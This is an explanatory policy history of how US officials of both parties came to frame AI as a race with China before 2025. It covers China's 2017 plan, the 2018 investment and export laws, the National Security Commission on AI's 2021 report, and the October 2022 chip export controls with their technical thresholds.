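# The bipartisan roots of the US framing of AI as a race with China, before 2025

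## What is the AI race framing, and where did it come from before 2021?

The AI race framing describes artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win and the other will lose. Donald Trump's second administration built its AI policy around this idea in 2025, when it made "dominance" the national goal, but officials and advisers from both parties had already been using versions of it for years. Four documents show how the framing developed: the 2021 final report of a commission on AI and national security, the Commerce Department's October 2022 limits on selling advanced chips to China, a national security memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024, and a November 2024 proposal from a congressional advisory body for a "Manhattan Project" to build human-level AI. Much of their vocabulary emerged between about 2014 and 2020, under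 Barack Obama and then during Trump's first term.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), made an early distinction between the rhetoric of an AI race and an actual race. They weighed the risks of both, including the risk that an actual race could lead to cut corners. They also thought the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced large ambitions.

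### Three claims in one word

People who speak of an AI race usually assert three things together, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

People who describe AI as a race with China claim, first, that China is a serious competitor. Anyone can test this factual claim by counting papers, patents, chips, engineers and working products, and the answer may well differ from one branch of AI to another.

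They also assert that the contest has a winner, which is true only if whoever gets ahead can stay ahead or gains something the runner-up cannot get later. Most technologies do not work this way. Countries that built railways later than others, for example, still got the benefit of them. The strongest version of the claim concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as humans at every kind of mental work. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the first mover's period of monopoly as "near infinity for the winner and fatal for the loser".

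Finally, they assert that speed should outrank other aims. Even someone convinced that there will be a winner would also have to believe that coming second would do more harm than rushing. The Lowy essay illustrates this with a product that has a 50% chance of exploding. Nobody would build it in a normal market, but two governments might if each feared the other getting there first more than it feared the explosion. Critics see danger in putting speed first. Chatham House (2023) warned that an aggressive race posture could lead states to sidestep ethical rules altogether, and Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a debate about whether the race itself is the greatest risk.

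A senator can therefore believe that China is a formidable rival, vote for research funding and investment screening, and reject the other two claims. Most official texts written before 2020 go little further than calling China a rival and recommending such measures.

### Who could decide and who could only advise

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 as a temporary advisory body of 15 commissioners. The chairs and senior minority members of six congressional committees picked 12 of them, and the secretaries of defense and commerce picked the other three. In his *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Trump (2018) welcomed the commission but objected that a body with so many congressional appointees could not sit in the executive branch. He said his administration would treat it as an independent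 entity.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is permanent, and it too only advises. The House Speaker, the House minority leader, and the Senate majority and minority leaders each choose three members, so its 12 seats split evenly between the parties. It holds hearings and sends Congress a yearly report with recommendations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Its head is an under secretary whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Under the *Export Control Reform* chapter of the United States Code (2019), the department keeps a list of controlled items and can require a licence to export them. A person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

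The National Security Council is the president's forum for foreign and military policy. The president chairs it, and cabinet secretaries fill most of its seats. The national security adviser runs its staff and does not need Senate confirmation. The council advises and coordinates, and the policies it produces bind federal agencies only because the president signs them.

Race rhetoric and binding policy can occur separately. The NSCAI could declare that America must win without committing anyone to act, and BIS could stop a chip shipment without mentioning a race.

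### The Pentagon's worry

The concern began with weapons. In November 2014 Obama's defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, a former Republican senator, launched a Defense Innovation Initiative and warned that the American military's technological edge was eroding as rivals modernised. His deputy, Robert Work, developed the idea into the Third Offset Strategy. The name referred to two earlier periods when the United States had used technology to make up for the Soviet Union's larger forces, first with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and then, from the 1970s, with precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft. Work put AI and autonomous machines at the centre of the new strategy.

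Planners of this kind think about a balance that has to be maintained year after year, with no finish line. "Strategic competition", the government's term for long-term rivalry in military, economic and technological power short of war, has no finish line either. Trump's Pentagon placed it above terrorism in its National Defense Strategy of January 2018. But the Third Offset gave AI a place in American thinking about China before most politicians took an interest in the subject, and Work, who helped create it, went on to become vice chair of the NSCAI.

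### China's 2017 plan and its readers

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) made the whole plan available in English within two weeks. The State Council wrote that AI "has become a new focus of international competition". It argued that the major developed countries were already treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and security, and that China had to build its own "first-mover advantage". American officials later reasoned in much the same way, with China as the country that had already started.

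The State Council set targets for three dates, with sums in Chinese yuan:

| Year | Aim for Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "In step with globally advanced levels" | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Some technologies at a "world-leading level" | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion | First AI laws, and a capacity to assess and control AI security |
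| 2030 | "The world's primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion | More comprehensive laws and ethical norms |

Alongside these ambitions, the State Council said China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition. But it conceded that China lagged behind developed countries overall. It said the country lacked high-end chips and major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, and that its supply of top talent was "far from meeting demand".

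The translators disagreed about how to interpret the plan. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) gives three interpretations. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden, compared the plan to a Santa's list and said it was no moonshot, because it had no single clear objective. He expected Beijing to fund it substantially, but thought it was a mistake to see it merely as a ploy for world domination, since it was aimed largely at domestic problems such as the cost of health care in an ageing country. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought the plan reflected a science ministry's effort to stay relevant as it lost influence, and they expected private companies to matter more than planners. Elsa Kania took the rivalry most seriously. She pointed to the detailed research agenda, the funding and the intention to share advances between civilian and military users,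 and concluded that China might surpass the United States.

None of them doubted that China was a serious competitor, but Triolo and Webster were sceptical that anyone could win. Many AI applications depend on data tied to a particular language or place, so a Chinese company with the best Chinese-language software in the world would not necessarily have anything to sell in English. They thought the variety within AI complicated the idea of one nation leading the field.

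People remembered the 2030 target. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, called it "attention-grabbing" and pointed out that Chinese technology companies had been investing heavily well before the government set any targets. By 2021 the NSCAI's leaders were writing of China's ambition to pass the United States within a decade, in a letter quoted in Chinascope's *Expert Group Issued Artificial Intelligence Report*. That was a fair reading of what Chinese planners wanted, since the world's primary centre of innovation would have to be ahead of the United States, but the target is poor evidence of what they could do.

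### The laws of 2018

When the plan came out, Washington was already arguing about Chinese investment in American AI start-ups, as Kania mentioned in her commentary. The argument concerned the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. John Cornyn of Texas, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, was drafting a bill to strengthen CFIUS. In the South China Morning Post's *US looking at restricting Chinese investment in artificial intelligence on security grounds*, an aide to Cornyn then described AI as "one of many leading-edge technologies that China seeks".

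Cornyn's bill, which became the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), had sponsors from both parties. Hanke (2021), in testimony to the USCC, named Dianne Feinstein of California as the lead Democratic cosponsor in the Senate. In the House, the Republican Robert Pittenger and the Democrat Denny Heck introduced the companion bill. Until then CFIUS had reviewed only mergers, acquisitions and takeovers that could give a foreigner control of an American business. The *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* extended its reach to smaller stakes in companies that develop critical technologies, such as a Chinese fund's purchase of a tenth of a start-up, if the stake brought a board seat, access to unpublished technical information or a say in decisions about the technology.

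The wording of the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) is milder than the politics around it. Congress opened the law with figures on the jobs that foreign investors create, quoted Eisenhower on the benefits of trade, and promised to "enthusiastically welcome and support foreign investment". It then suggested that reviewers might consider whether a deal involved "a country of special concern" with a "demonstrated or declared strategic goal" of acquiring technology that would affect "United States leadership", but it named no country. Descriptions of the law were blunter. The Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* traces FIRRMA to concern over "Chinese and other foreign investment". While the bill was still before Congress, Trump backed it in a statement from the White House (2018) as a tool against "predatory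 investment practices".

A second law, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), passed as part of the same defence act. The previous export control statute had expired in 2001, and ECRA gave BIS a permanent legal footing again. Congress declared that national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. It added that this leadership depends on American companies being able to compete in global markets, and told officials to use controls "only to the extent necessary". This suggests that lawmakers did not put slowing China above every other goal.

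Both laws depended on a list that did not yet exist. Congress told the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Once listed, a technology would come under export controls, and certain foreign investments in companies working on it would require a filing with CFIUS. Rafaelof (2021), in *Unfinished Business*, a USCC staff paper, credits the two acts to a "bipartisan consensus regarding risks from China" but reports little progress on the list. In November 2018 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on 45 sample technologies in 14 categories, including AI, and received 246 responses. In January 2020 it put a temporary control on one narrow use of neural networks, for analysing geospatial images, without identifying it as part of the list. In June 2020 it named its first official "emerging technologies", 24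 items related to chemical and biological weapons. By June 2021 there was still no final list, although foreign investors had put just over $17 billion into American AI start-ups in 2019 and 2020. NSCAI's *Chapter 14*, from the 2021 final report, goes further, saying that Commerce had not identified a single technology under the provision. These technologies were difficult to define, but Commerce's slow pace is hard to reconcile with a belief that the country was in an urgent race.

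Trump signed the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act on 13 August 2018. In section 1051, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) and asked it how the United States could keep a technological advantage in AI. The American Institute of Physics's policy news service reported that Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, was the key lawmaker behind that provision. *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone in AI* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, took the act's AI sections as a sign that Congress was aware of competition with China, as well as of ethics and partnerships with private companies.

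### From leading to winning

On 11 February 2019, Trump issued an executive order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He declared that the United States "is the world leader" in AI and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" that leadership. He did not name China, but he referred to "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" that might try to acquire American technology. In *President Trump Launches AI Strategy for Federal Government* (2019), lawyers at Mayer Brown interpreted this as an implicit response to Chinese efforts.

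The order was modest in practice. Trump told agencies to treat AI as a research priority "as appropriate" to their missions, to open more federal data and computing power to researchers, and to plan for technical standards. The order provided no money, which only Congress can appropriate. Trump gave his national security adviser 120 days to organise a plan, which could be secret, to protect the American advantage. He also told agencies to cut barriers to the "safe testing and deployment" of AI while protecting civil liberties and privacy, and he did not rank these aims below leadership.

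The language of victory came from the advisers on the NSCAI, whose *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) declared in March 2020 that they were determined to "accelerate U.S. efforts to win the AI competition". Leadership can be shared or lost by degrees, but if one country can win a competition, another can lose it. Even so, the commissioners did not put speed above everything, and their six headings included cooperation with allies and "ethical and responsible AI". In January 2025 Trump reused his own 2019 formula but changed the noun to "dominance". *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, as reproduced by the Benton Institute, made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global artificial intelligence dominance".

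## What did the National Security Commission on AI say about China in 2021?

The NSCAI sent its final report to Congress and President Biden on 1 March 2021. Its 15 members had approved the text unanimously, according to the press release that Datanami (2021) carried. They had worked for about two years, nearly all of it under Trump. The report runs to some 750 pages, with 16 chapters of argument followed by "blueprints" that contain draft bills and executive orders.

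### The fifteen commissioners

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Mac Thornberry, the Texas Republican who then led the House Armed Services Committee, nominated him. The Democrat Jack Reed nominated the vice chair, Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary who had developed the Third Offset Strategy. In 2018 Republicans chaired all six committees that could nominate members and Democrats held the senior minority seats, so each party filled six places. Trump's defense secretary, James Mattis, filled two more, and his commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, filled one.

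Politicians from both parties nominated technology executives to the commission. According to the NSCAI's published list of nominations, the Democrat Adam Smith chose Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, while the Republicans Devin Nunes and Greg Walden chose Safra Catz, who ran Oracle, and Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business. Mattis chose Andrew Moore, who by then was head of AI at Google's cloud business. When the commission approved the report, at a meeting VentureBeat covered, Jassy was months away from becoming chief executive of Amazon.

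Most of the others came from universities, research institutes, government laboratories and investment firms. Jason Matheny had founded a centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security. Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist, had founded the CIA-backed investment fund In-Q-Tel. Inside Defense reported that he sat on technical advisory boards at Google and Lockheed Martin.

### From "not prepared" to "win"

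In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work first criticized their own government, writing that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commissioners thought American companies and universities led the field, but they complained that federal agencies could not hire enough engineers and that the country no longer made the most advanced chips. A single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of those chips. The commissioners wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025.

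Schmidt and Work then turned to China, calling it "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". Eleven days after the report came out, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told two House subcommittees in *Joint Written Testimony* that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States within a decade "if current trends do not change". They were asking Congress to change those trends.

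The commission thought it mattered which country led in AI partly because a lead tends to grow. The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* says that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". NSCAI's *Draft Final Report*, from January 2021, explains the mechanism more fully. A company with more users gathers more data, which lets it train better algorithms, which improve the product and attract still more users, until a few platforms hold the market. The commissioners feared that if those platforms were Chinese, Beijing could harvest foreign users' data and put pressure on other governments.

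This case for a lasting winner depends on data from one market being useful in the next, not on AGI or a sudden breakthrough. Triolo and Webster had doubted in 2017 that data would transfer this way, pointing out that much AI data is specific to a language or place.

Schmidt and Work also described the contest as "a values competition" and called China's use of AI at home a "chilling precedent". In the January draft, the commissioners cited the surveillance of the Uyghur minority but conceded that more than half of the world's advanced democracies used AI surveillance of some kind. They argued that states would differ mainly in the rules governing it. By that reasoning, a democracy could build the best AI and still lose the contest of values by using it badly.

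The commissioners concluded that the government must "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it". They proposed a White House Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the vice president, to write a national technology strategy and settle disputes between security and economic officials. They denied wanting a state-directed economy or a five-year plan. But Schmidt and Work dismissed "abstract criticism of industrial policy", and noted that Eisenhower, a fiscally conservative Republican, had worked with a Democratic Congress to commit $10 billion to the interstate highways.

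The commissioners believed that China was a serious competitor and that someone would win, but they did not put speed above every other aim. In the draft they borrowed a basketball coach's motto, "be quick, but don't hurry", and warned that haste would be dangerous if it made the public lose confidence in AI. The report has a chapter on testing and reliability. Schmidt and Work wanted countries to "race together" towards goals such as new vaccines. But the commissioners also thought delay would leave a later generation with outdated weapons against a modern enemy.

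The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* compared the report to Cold War claims of a weapons "gap", with China in the place of the Soviet Union. The comparison is a criticism because the most famous of those gaps, the missile gap of the late 1950s, turned out not to exist, though that doesn't show whether the gap with China was real.

### How good was the evidence for an "AI peer"?

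In the January draft, the commissioners' central judgement about China was that it was a peer. The only source they cited for this was a 2020 essay, *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, by Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, the commission's chair. For the claim that China could pass the United States within a decade, they cited the Global AI Index, a ranking of countries that the British news outlet Tortoise Media had published in December 2019.

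The commissioners worded their claims more carefully in *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the ninth chapter of NSCAI's published report. They acknowledged that the leading indexes "generally place the United States ahead of China", but said that the gap was closing quickly and that China stood "a reasonable chance" of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation in the coming decade. They cited Chinese advances in language processing and facial recognition, a large body of respected research papers, and heavy investment by Chinese technology companies. They also noted that China had a series of government plans for AI, while the United States had speeches and memorandums.

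The word "peer" fits some parts of AI better than others. It was a fair description of China's research. According to Brookings, Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, in 2022. Such counts can overstate China's strength if they include the many Chinese scientists who work abroad. The NSCAI itself estimated that 85% to 90% of Chinese PhD graduates stay in the United States.

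China was ahead in a few applications. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) named facial recognition and some payment technology, and reported Schmidt's remark that America might not need to lead in mass surveillance.

China lagged behind in chips. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action*, the detailed companion to its chapter on protecting technology, noted that China was the world's largest importer of chipmaking equipment, with 29% of global imports from 2014 to 2018. None of the largest or most sophisticated makers of that equipment was based there. The same chapter's proposals only make sense if China was well behind.

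The forecast has until about 2031 to come true. So far it has held up better than the evidence cited for it. Stanford's AI Index for 2026, quoted in Futurism, found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, on a ranking of how well models answer users. The two countries had swapped the top place several times since early 2025. The commissioners were right that the gap would narrow, though China had not established a lasting lead. They based their argument on phone payments, cameras and research papers, and did not foresee that chatbots would become the usual measure of who was ahead two years later.

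### What the commissioners asked for

Commissioners Schmidt and Work asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research and spread access to it. They called the sum "a modest down payment" and envisioned hundreds of billions in federal spending over the coming years. In their testimony, they asked Congress to double civilian AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion a year in 2026, which implies a starting point of about $1 billion in 2021.

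The commission wanted about $35 billion more over five years to revive chipmaking in the United States, along with a refundable tax credit worth 40% of what companies invested in chip plants. Matt Sheehan, a China analyst, calculated in MacroPolo's *American Leadership on AI Requires a Partisan Cease Fire* (2021) that the $35 billion was 1.8% of the Covid relief package Congress had just passed.

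The chip money was meant to keep the United States "at least two generations ahead of China". A generation is a step in manufacturing that fits more transistors into the same space, and the industry labels these steps in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones. The commissioners wanted to maintain the lead both by moving faster and by holding China back. Moving faster looked hard in 2021, since Intel was the only American company still trying to make the most advanced chips, and Axios reported that it was struggling to keep up with Samsung in South Korea and TSMC in Taiwan.

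To hold China back, the commissioners focused on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The newest kind used extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and was the only kind that could mass-produce chips at 5 nm. An older kind, argon fluoride immersion, was the only other tool that could mass-produce chips at 28 nm or below. The United States could not block sales of these machines alone, because the companies that made them were Dutch and Japanese. The commissioners therefore proposed that all three governments adopt a policy of "presumptive denial" for sales to China, under which officials refuse an export licence unless the seller gives a strong reason to grant it.

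The commissioners presented this as a narrow measure, and in some ways it was. They warned that sweeping controls on general-purpose chips could substantially damage the American industry. They thought controls on AI algorithms would probably fail because the algorithms were widely available. In a draft executive order, they wrote that such policies were meant to slow competitors, "not stop them in their tracks". American companies could keep selling high-end AI chips to China if they certified that the buyer would not use them for human rights abuses and sent the government a quarterly list of sales.

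The lithography proposal was tougher than that language suggests. The commissioners expected it to keep China away from the newest chips. They wrote that it would also degrade China's existing factories for somewhat older chips by making repairs difficult. Still, they aimed to preserve a fixed lead, a goal the Biden administration dropped when it wrote the October 2022 controls.

The commissioners also pressed the Commerce Department to produce the technology lists that Congress had ordered in 2018. They called the delay "unacceptable" and wanted first versions by the end of 2021. In November 2019, Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic leader, had written together to the commerce secretary to complain about the delay.

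### Competing without a full break

Sheehan counted nearly 700 uses of "China" or "Chinese" in the report, but noticed that its core recommendations had little to do with China. They concerned how Washington is organised, how it spends money and where it finds talented people. He thought the main obstacle to America in the competition was domestic, above all the partisan fighting that stops Congress from acting.

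The commissioners wrote that American schools and universities lacked the capacity and quality to produce enough AI specialists. They proposed green cards for everyone who earns a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at an American university, twice as many employment-based green cards, and new visas for entrepreneurs. Many of the beneficiaries would have been Chinese. In NSCAI's *Technology Protection*, the commissioners said outright that the United States gains from welcoming China's best doctoral students, but they wanted officials to give special review to the smaller group of visa applicants linked to foreign military or intelligence organisations.

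The United States and China shared supply chains, laboratories and investors, and the commissioners thought that dramatic steps to cut these ties could be costly for Americans. They wrote that the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce". They called their alternative "targeted disentanglement", which meant separating the two economies in a few sectors critical to security and leaving most of the rest alone.

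In the ninth chapter, the commissioners also proposed a regular, high-level dialogue with Beijing on science and technology, in which the two governments would look for joint work on problems such as climate change and natural disasters and raise their complaints about particular uses of AI. Elsewhere they proposed talks with competitors on how AI might destabilise a military crisis. They asked Washington to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China, but they opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. Writers in Defense One (2021) expected the commission's judgements on such weapons to be the most controversial part of the report.

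The commission's moderate recommendations were prominent in 2021 coverage. Klein's report for the South China Morning Post opened with the advice against complete decoupling. Later accounts are less complete. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists the commission's demands as more research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and technology companies, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The commission did ask for all of these, but it also asked for more Chinese students and a standing dialogue with Beijing, which the article's list omits.

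### What became law or policy

The commissioners sent recommendations to Congress as they worked, and some became law before the report was finished. In March 2021 they thanked Congress for including a number of them in the previous year's defence act.

Of the NSCAI's proposals, those on chipmaking came closest to being met. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents American chip companies, the CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing grants, $13 billion for research and workforce programmes, and a 25% tax credit. The grants were slightly larger than the commission had proposed, and the credit was much smaller. ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank that favours such subsidies, urged Congress to extend the credit beyond its expiry at the end of 2026. The idea for the act did not originate with the NSCAI, however. The industry association says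 the act was conceived and first authorised during Trump's first term, before the commission's final report came out.

Other requests were less successful. Biden never created the Technology Competitiveness Council, although Sheehan had thought it the easiest request to meet because a president could do it with a signature. As Sheehan had feared, Congress did not pass the green card proposals. The commissioners also wanted Pentagon spending on AI to rise fivefold, but according to Transformer's figures, the department's AI budget requests slightly more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

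Congress paid for factories, and the export controls went beyond what the commissioners had recommended, but the immigration plans were not adopted. The commissioners had designed an "interlocking" strategy, in which controls on China were supposed to accompany both investment and openness at home. They aren't to blame for the parts that others left out, but they had chosen to present a mostly domestic programme as an answer to China, and the parts aimed most directly at China were easier to agree on than a change to immigration law.

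Some of the commission's influence came through its people who took government jobs. Within weeks of the report, Biden appointed Matheny to three White House roles dealing with technology and national security. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he served in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. Transformer, citing WIRED's reporting, names him among a handful of officials whose work led to the October 2022 chip controls. He left about four months before the controls came out, so he must have helped prepare them.

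### Schmidt's second commission

The NSCAI closed in 2021, as Congress had intended, but Schmidt kept much of it going through the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private organisation that a Schmidt family fund pays for. He set it up with Work and the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari. *Working the Refs*, an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found that he had taken most of the commission's staff with him.

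The message was much the same in SCSP's *National Action Plan for U.S. Advantage in Advanced Compute and Microelectronics*, published in November 2023. The plan called it a national security imperative for America and its allies to lead in chips, and warned that "continued leadership is not assured". Transformer counts Schmidt and SCSP among a group of funders, think tanks and technology leaders who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on AI and China. By June 2025 SCSP was holding an AI exhibition in Washington, which Goldman (2025) covered for Fortune in *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it*.

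Members of both parties had chosen the commissioners, and Congress could question them about their work, whereas SCSP answered to its funder. In 2025 Schmidt argued publicly against a Manhattan Project for AGI, so he did not simply become more hawkish at SCSP.

### Who stood to gain?

Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise protests at Google against its work on a Pentagon drone project, called the NSCAI an "extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body". In *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021), a WIRED article, she said the commission's work could bring big technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars.

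Her objection fits particular recommendations. The commissioners wanted a national research infrastructure built partly from cloud computing, and the White House science office to "broker commercial cloud credits for universities". Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all sell cloud computing, and each had a senior executive on the commission. Schmidt's interests were broader. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, found that his financial disclosure ran to 38 pages, far longer than his colleagues', and that the government withheld all of it from the public. EPIC also sued the commission over its secrecy, saying that none of its full meetings or working groups in the first year were open to outsiders.

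None of this was unusual for Washington. An article on Newsio describes years of failed attempts to tighten the ethics rules for outside advisory bodies, including a 2010 order by Obama that barred registered lobbyists from serving on them. The government scaled back the ban after a group of lobbyists sued.

The commissioners argued in their defence that the work needed people who knew the technology. Schmidt and Work wrote that the business leaders on the commission were the most frustrated by the government's slowness, because they had seen large organisations adopt AI and knew it could be done. Congress also knew whom it was appointing. Executives of the four cloud companies held four of the 15 seats, and the academics and former officials who had no cloud services to sell voted for the same text. The commission approved it in a public vote. Schmidt and Work also worried in their letter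 that only a few big companies could afford the largest breakthroughs, and they presented the research infrastructure as a way for universities and smaller firms to compete.

That defence is stronger for the commission's claims about China than for its advice on spending and procurement. Outsiders can check whether China publishes more papers or lacks lithography machines, regardless of the commissioners' financial interests. It is much harder for them to assess whether $40 billion is the right sum, or whether the Pentagon should buy more commercial AI and buy it sooner. Congress had to rely on the commissioners' judgement there, and some commissioners worked for the likely suppliers.

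## How did the October 2022 chip controls change the goal?

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, the private organisation that Eric Schmidt had built out of the NSCAI. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that American export controls had long used a "sliding scale" to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of rivals. As American technology improved, China could buy better products too, as long as it remained behind. Sullivan abandoned that approach for what he called foundational technologies, such as advanced logic chips, which do calculations, and memory chips, saying that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in them.

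Three weeks later, on 7 October, BIS issued rules that cut China off from the best AI chips and from much of the equipment for making them. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary in charge of export administration, repeated Sullivan's phrase when she explained the rules to exporters the following week. She said in her *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022) that the measures "seek to accomplish" such a lead. In the rule itself, BIS justified the controls by citing Chinese weapons and surveillance and did not mention the size of America's lead.

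Unlike the NSCAI's goal of keeping the US at least two generations ahead in chipmaking, the goal of as large a lead as possible gives officials no way to check whether they have met it. They have a reason to add restrictions whenever China catches up a little, and no obvious point at which to stop.

Sullivan also saw a more aggressive use for export controls. Earlier that year the United States and its allies had cut Russia off from advanced technology after the invasion of Ukraine, and he claimed that the Russians were now putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that controls could be "a new strategic asset" for harming adversaries, as well as for keeping dangerous goods from them. But he did not speak of a race, and his strategy combined protecting technology with funding research, attracting foreign talent and working with allies.

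A 2026 study of Biden's China policy by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, draws on interviews with 33 former Biden officials and traces the new goal to how companies train AI. Companies split the work among thousands of chips, so one that can buy only older chips can compensate by buying more. That wastes electricity and money, but the officials assumed China would find a way around those costs. China's total computing power could therefore catch up even if all its chips stayed two generations behind.

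### Which chips needed a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to describe the restricted chips in numbers. When one exporter asked what definition of AI the agency had used, Kendler replied that the controls depended on "the technical parameters of the chip" and not on a definition. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions.

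One was processing power, which BIS calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip could perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold was 4,800. A chip would reach it by performing 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16 = 4,800) or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

The other was interconnect speed, meaning how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. The threshold was 600 gigabytes a second, counting traffic in both directions. This speed matters most in big data centres, where thousands of chips work on one problem and constantly exchange results.

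Nvidia's A100, then one of the company's two flagship AI chips, met both conditions, with an interconnect that ran at exactly the limit of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version for Chinese customers that Reuters reported on that November (Euronews, 2022). Its interconnect ran at 400 gigabytes a second. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, its other main specifications were the same or nearly the same as the A100's. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could sell the A800 without one, however fast it calculated. The company said the chip met the government's "clear test" and buyers could not reprogram it to go faster.

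An analyst quoted in ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List* considered the slower interconnect a significant downgrade for data centres with thousands of chips. US officials evidently didn't think the downgrade was enough. Sullivan later conceded, in Jordan Schneider's interview *Jake Sullivan*, that the interconnect test "didn't make sense" and that officials had to rewrite the controls partly for that reason.

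BIS adopted a "presumption of denial" for chips that needed a licence, as the NSCAI had proposed for lithography machines. It made an exception for American and allied companies operating in China, whose applications it would judge case by case.

### Factories, foreign goods and American workers

With chipmaking equipment, BIS mostly looked at where a machine was going. An exporter needed a licence to send any item under American export rules, even an ordinary spare part, to a factory in China that made chips beyond a certain level. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the thresholds:

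| Type of chip | What it does | Factories covered |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Calculates | 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with transistors that are not flat |
| DRAM | Holds data a computer is working on | 18 nanometres or less |
| NAND flash | Stores data when the power is off | 128 layers or more |

The same machine could therefore go to a factory making older chips but not to one making advanced chips. An exporter who didn't know what a factory made needed a licence too. BIS also restricted a few specialised tools wherever in China they were going, along with parts that Chinese companies could use to build their own chipmaking machines.

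Many of the relevant goods never enter the United States. Nvidia designs its chips there, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The first Trump administration ran into this problem in 2019, when it put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on a trade blacklist. Suppliers replied that their goods were not American exports because they did not ship from the United States, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), a history of the controls based on interviews with more than two dozen officials.

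In 2020 Trump's officials turned to the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, BIS claims authority over an item made abroad if certain American technology or software went into making it, or if the factory depends on equipment derived from American technology, as every advanced chip factory does. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls at the National Security Council, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that Trump's officials had used the rule against one company and that the Biden administration adapted it to deny certain kinds of chips to a whole country. If a Chinese firm designs a chip that meets both of BIS's conditions and asks TSMC to manufacture it, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it. BIS applied a broader version of the rule to 28 Chinese organisations, including supercomputer centres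 and the AI company SenseTime.

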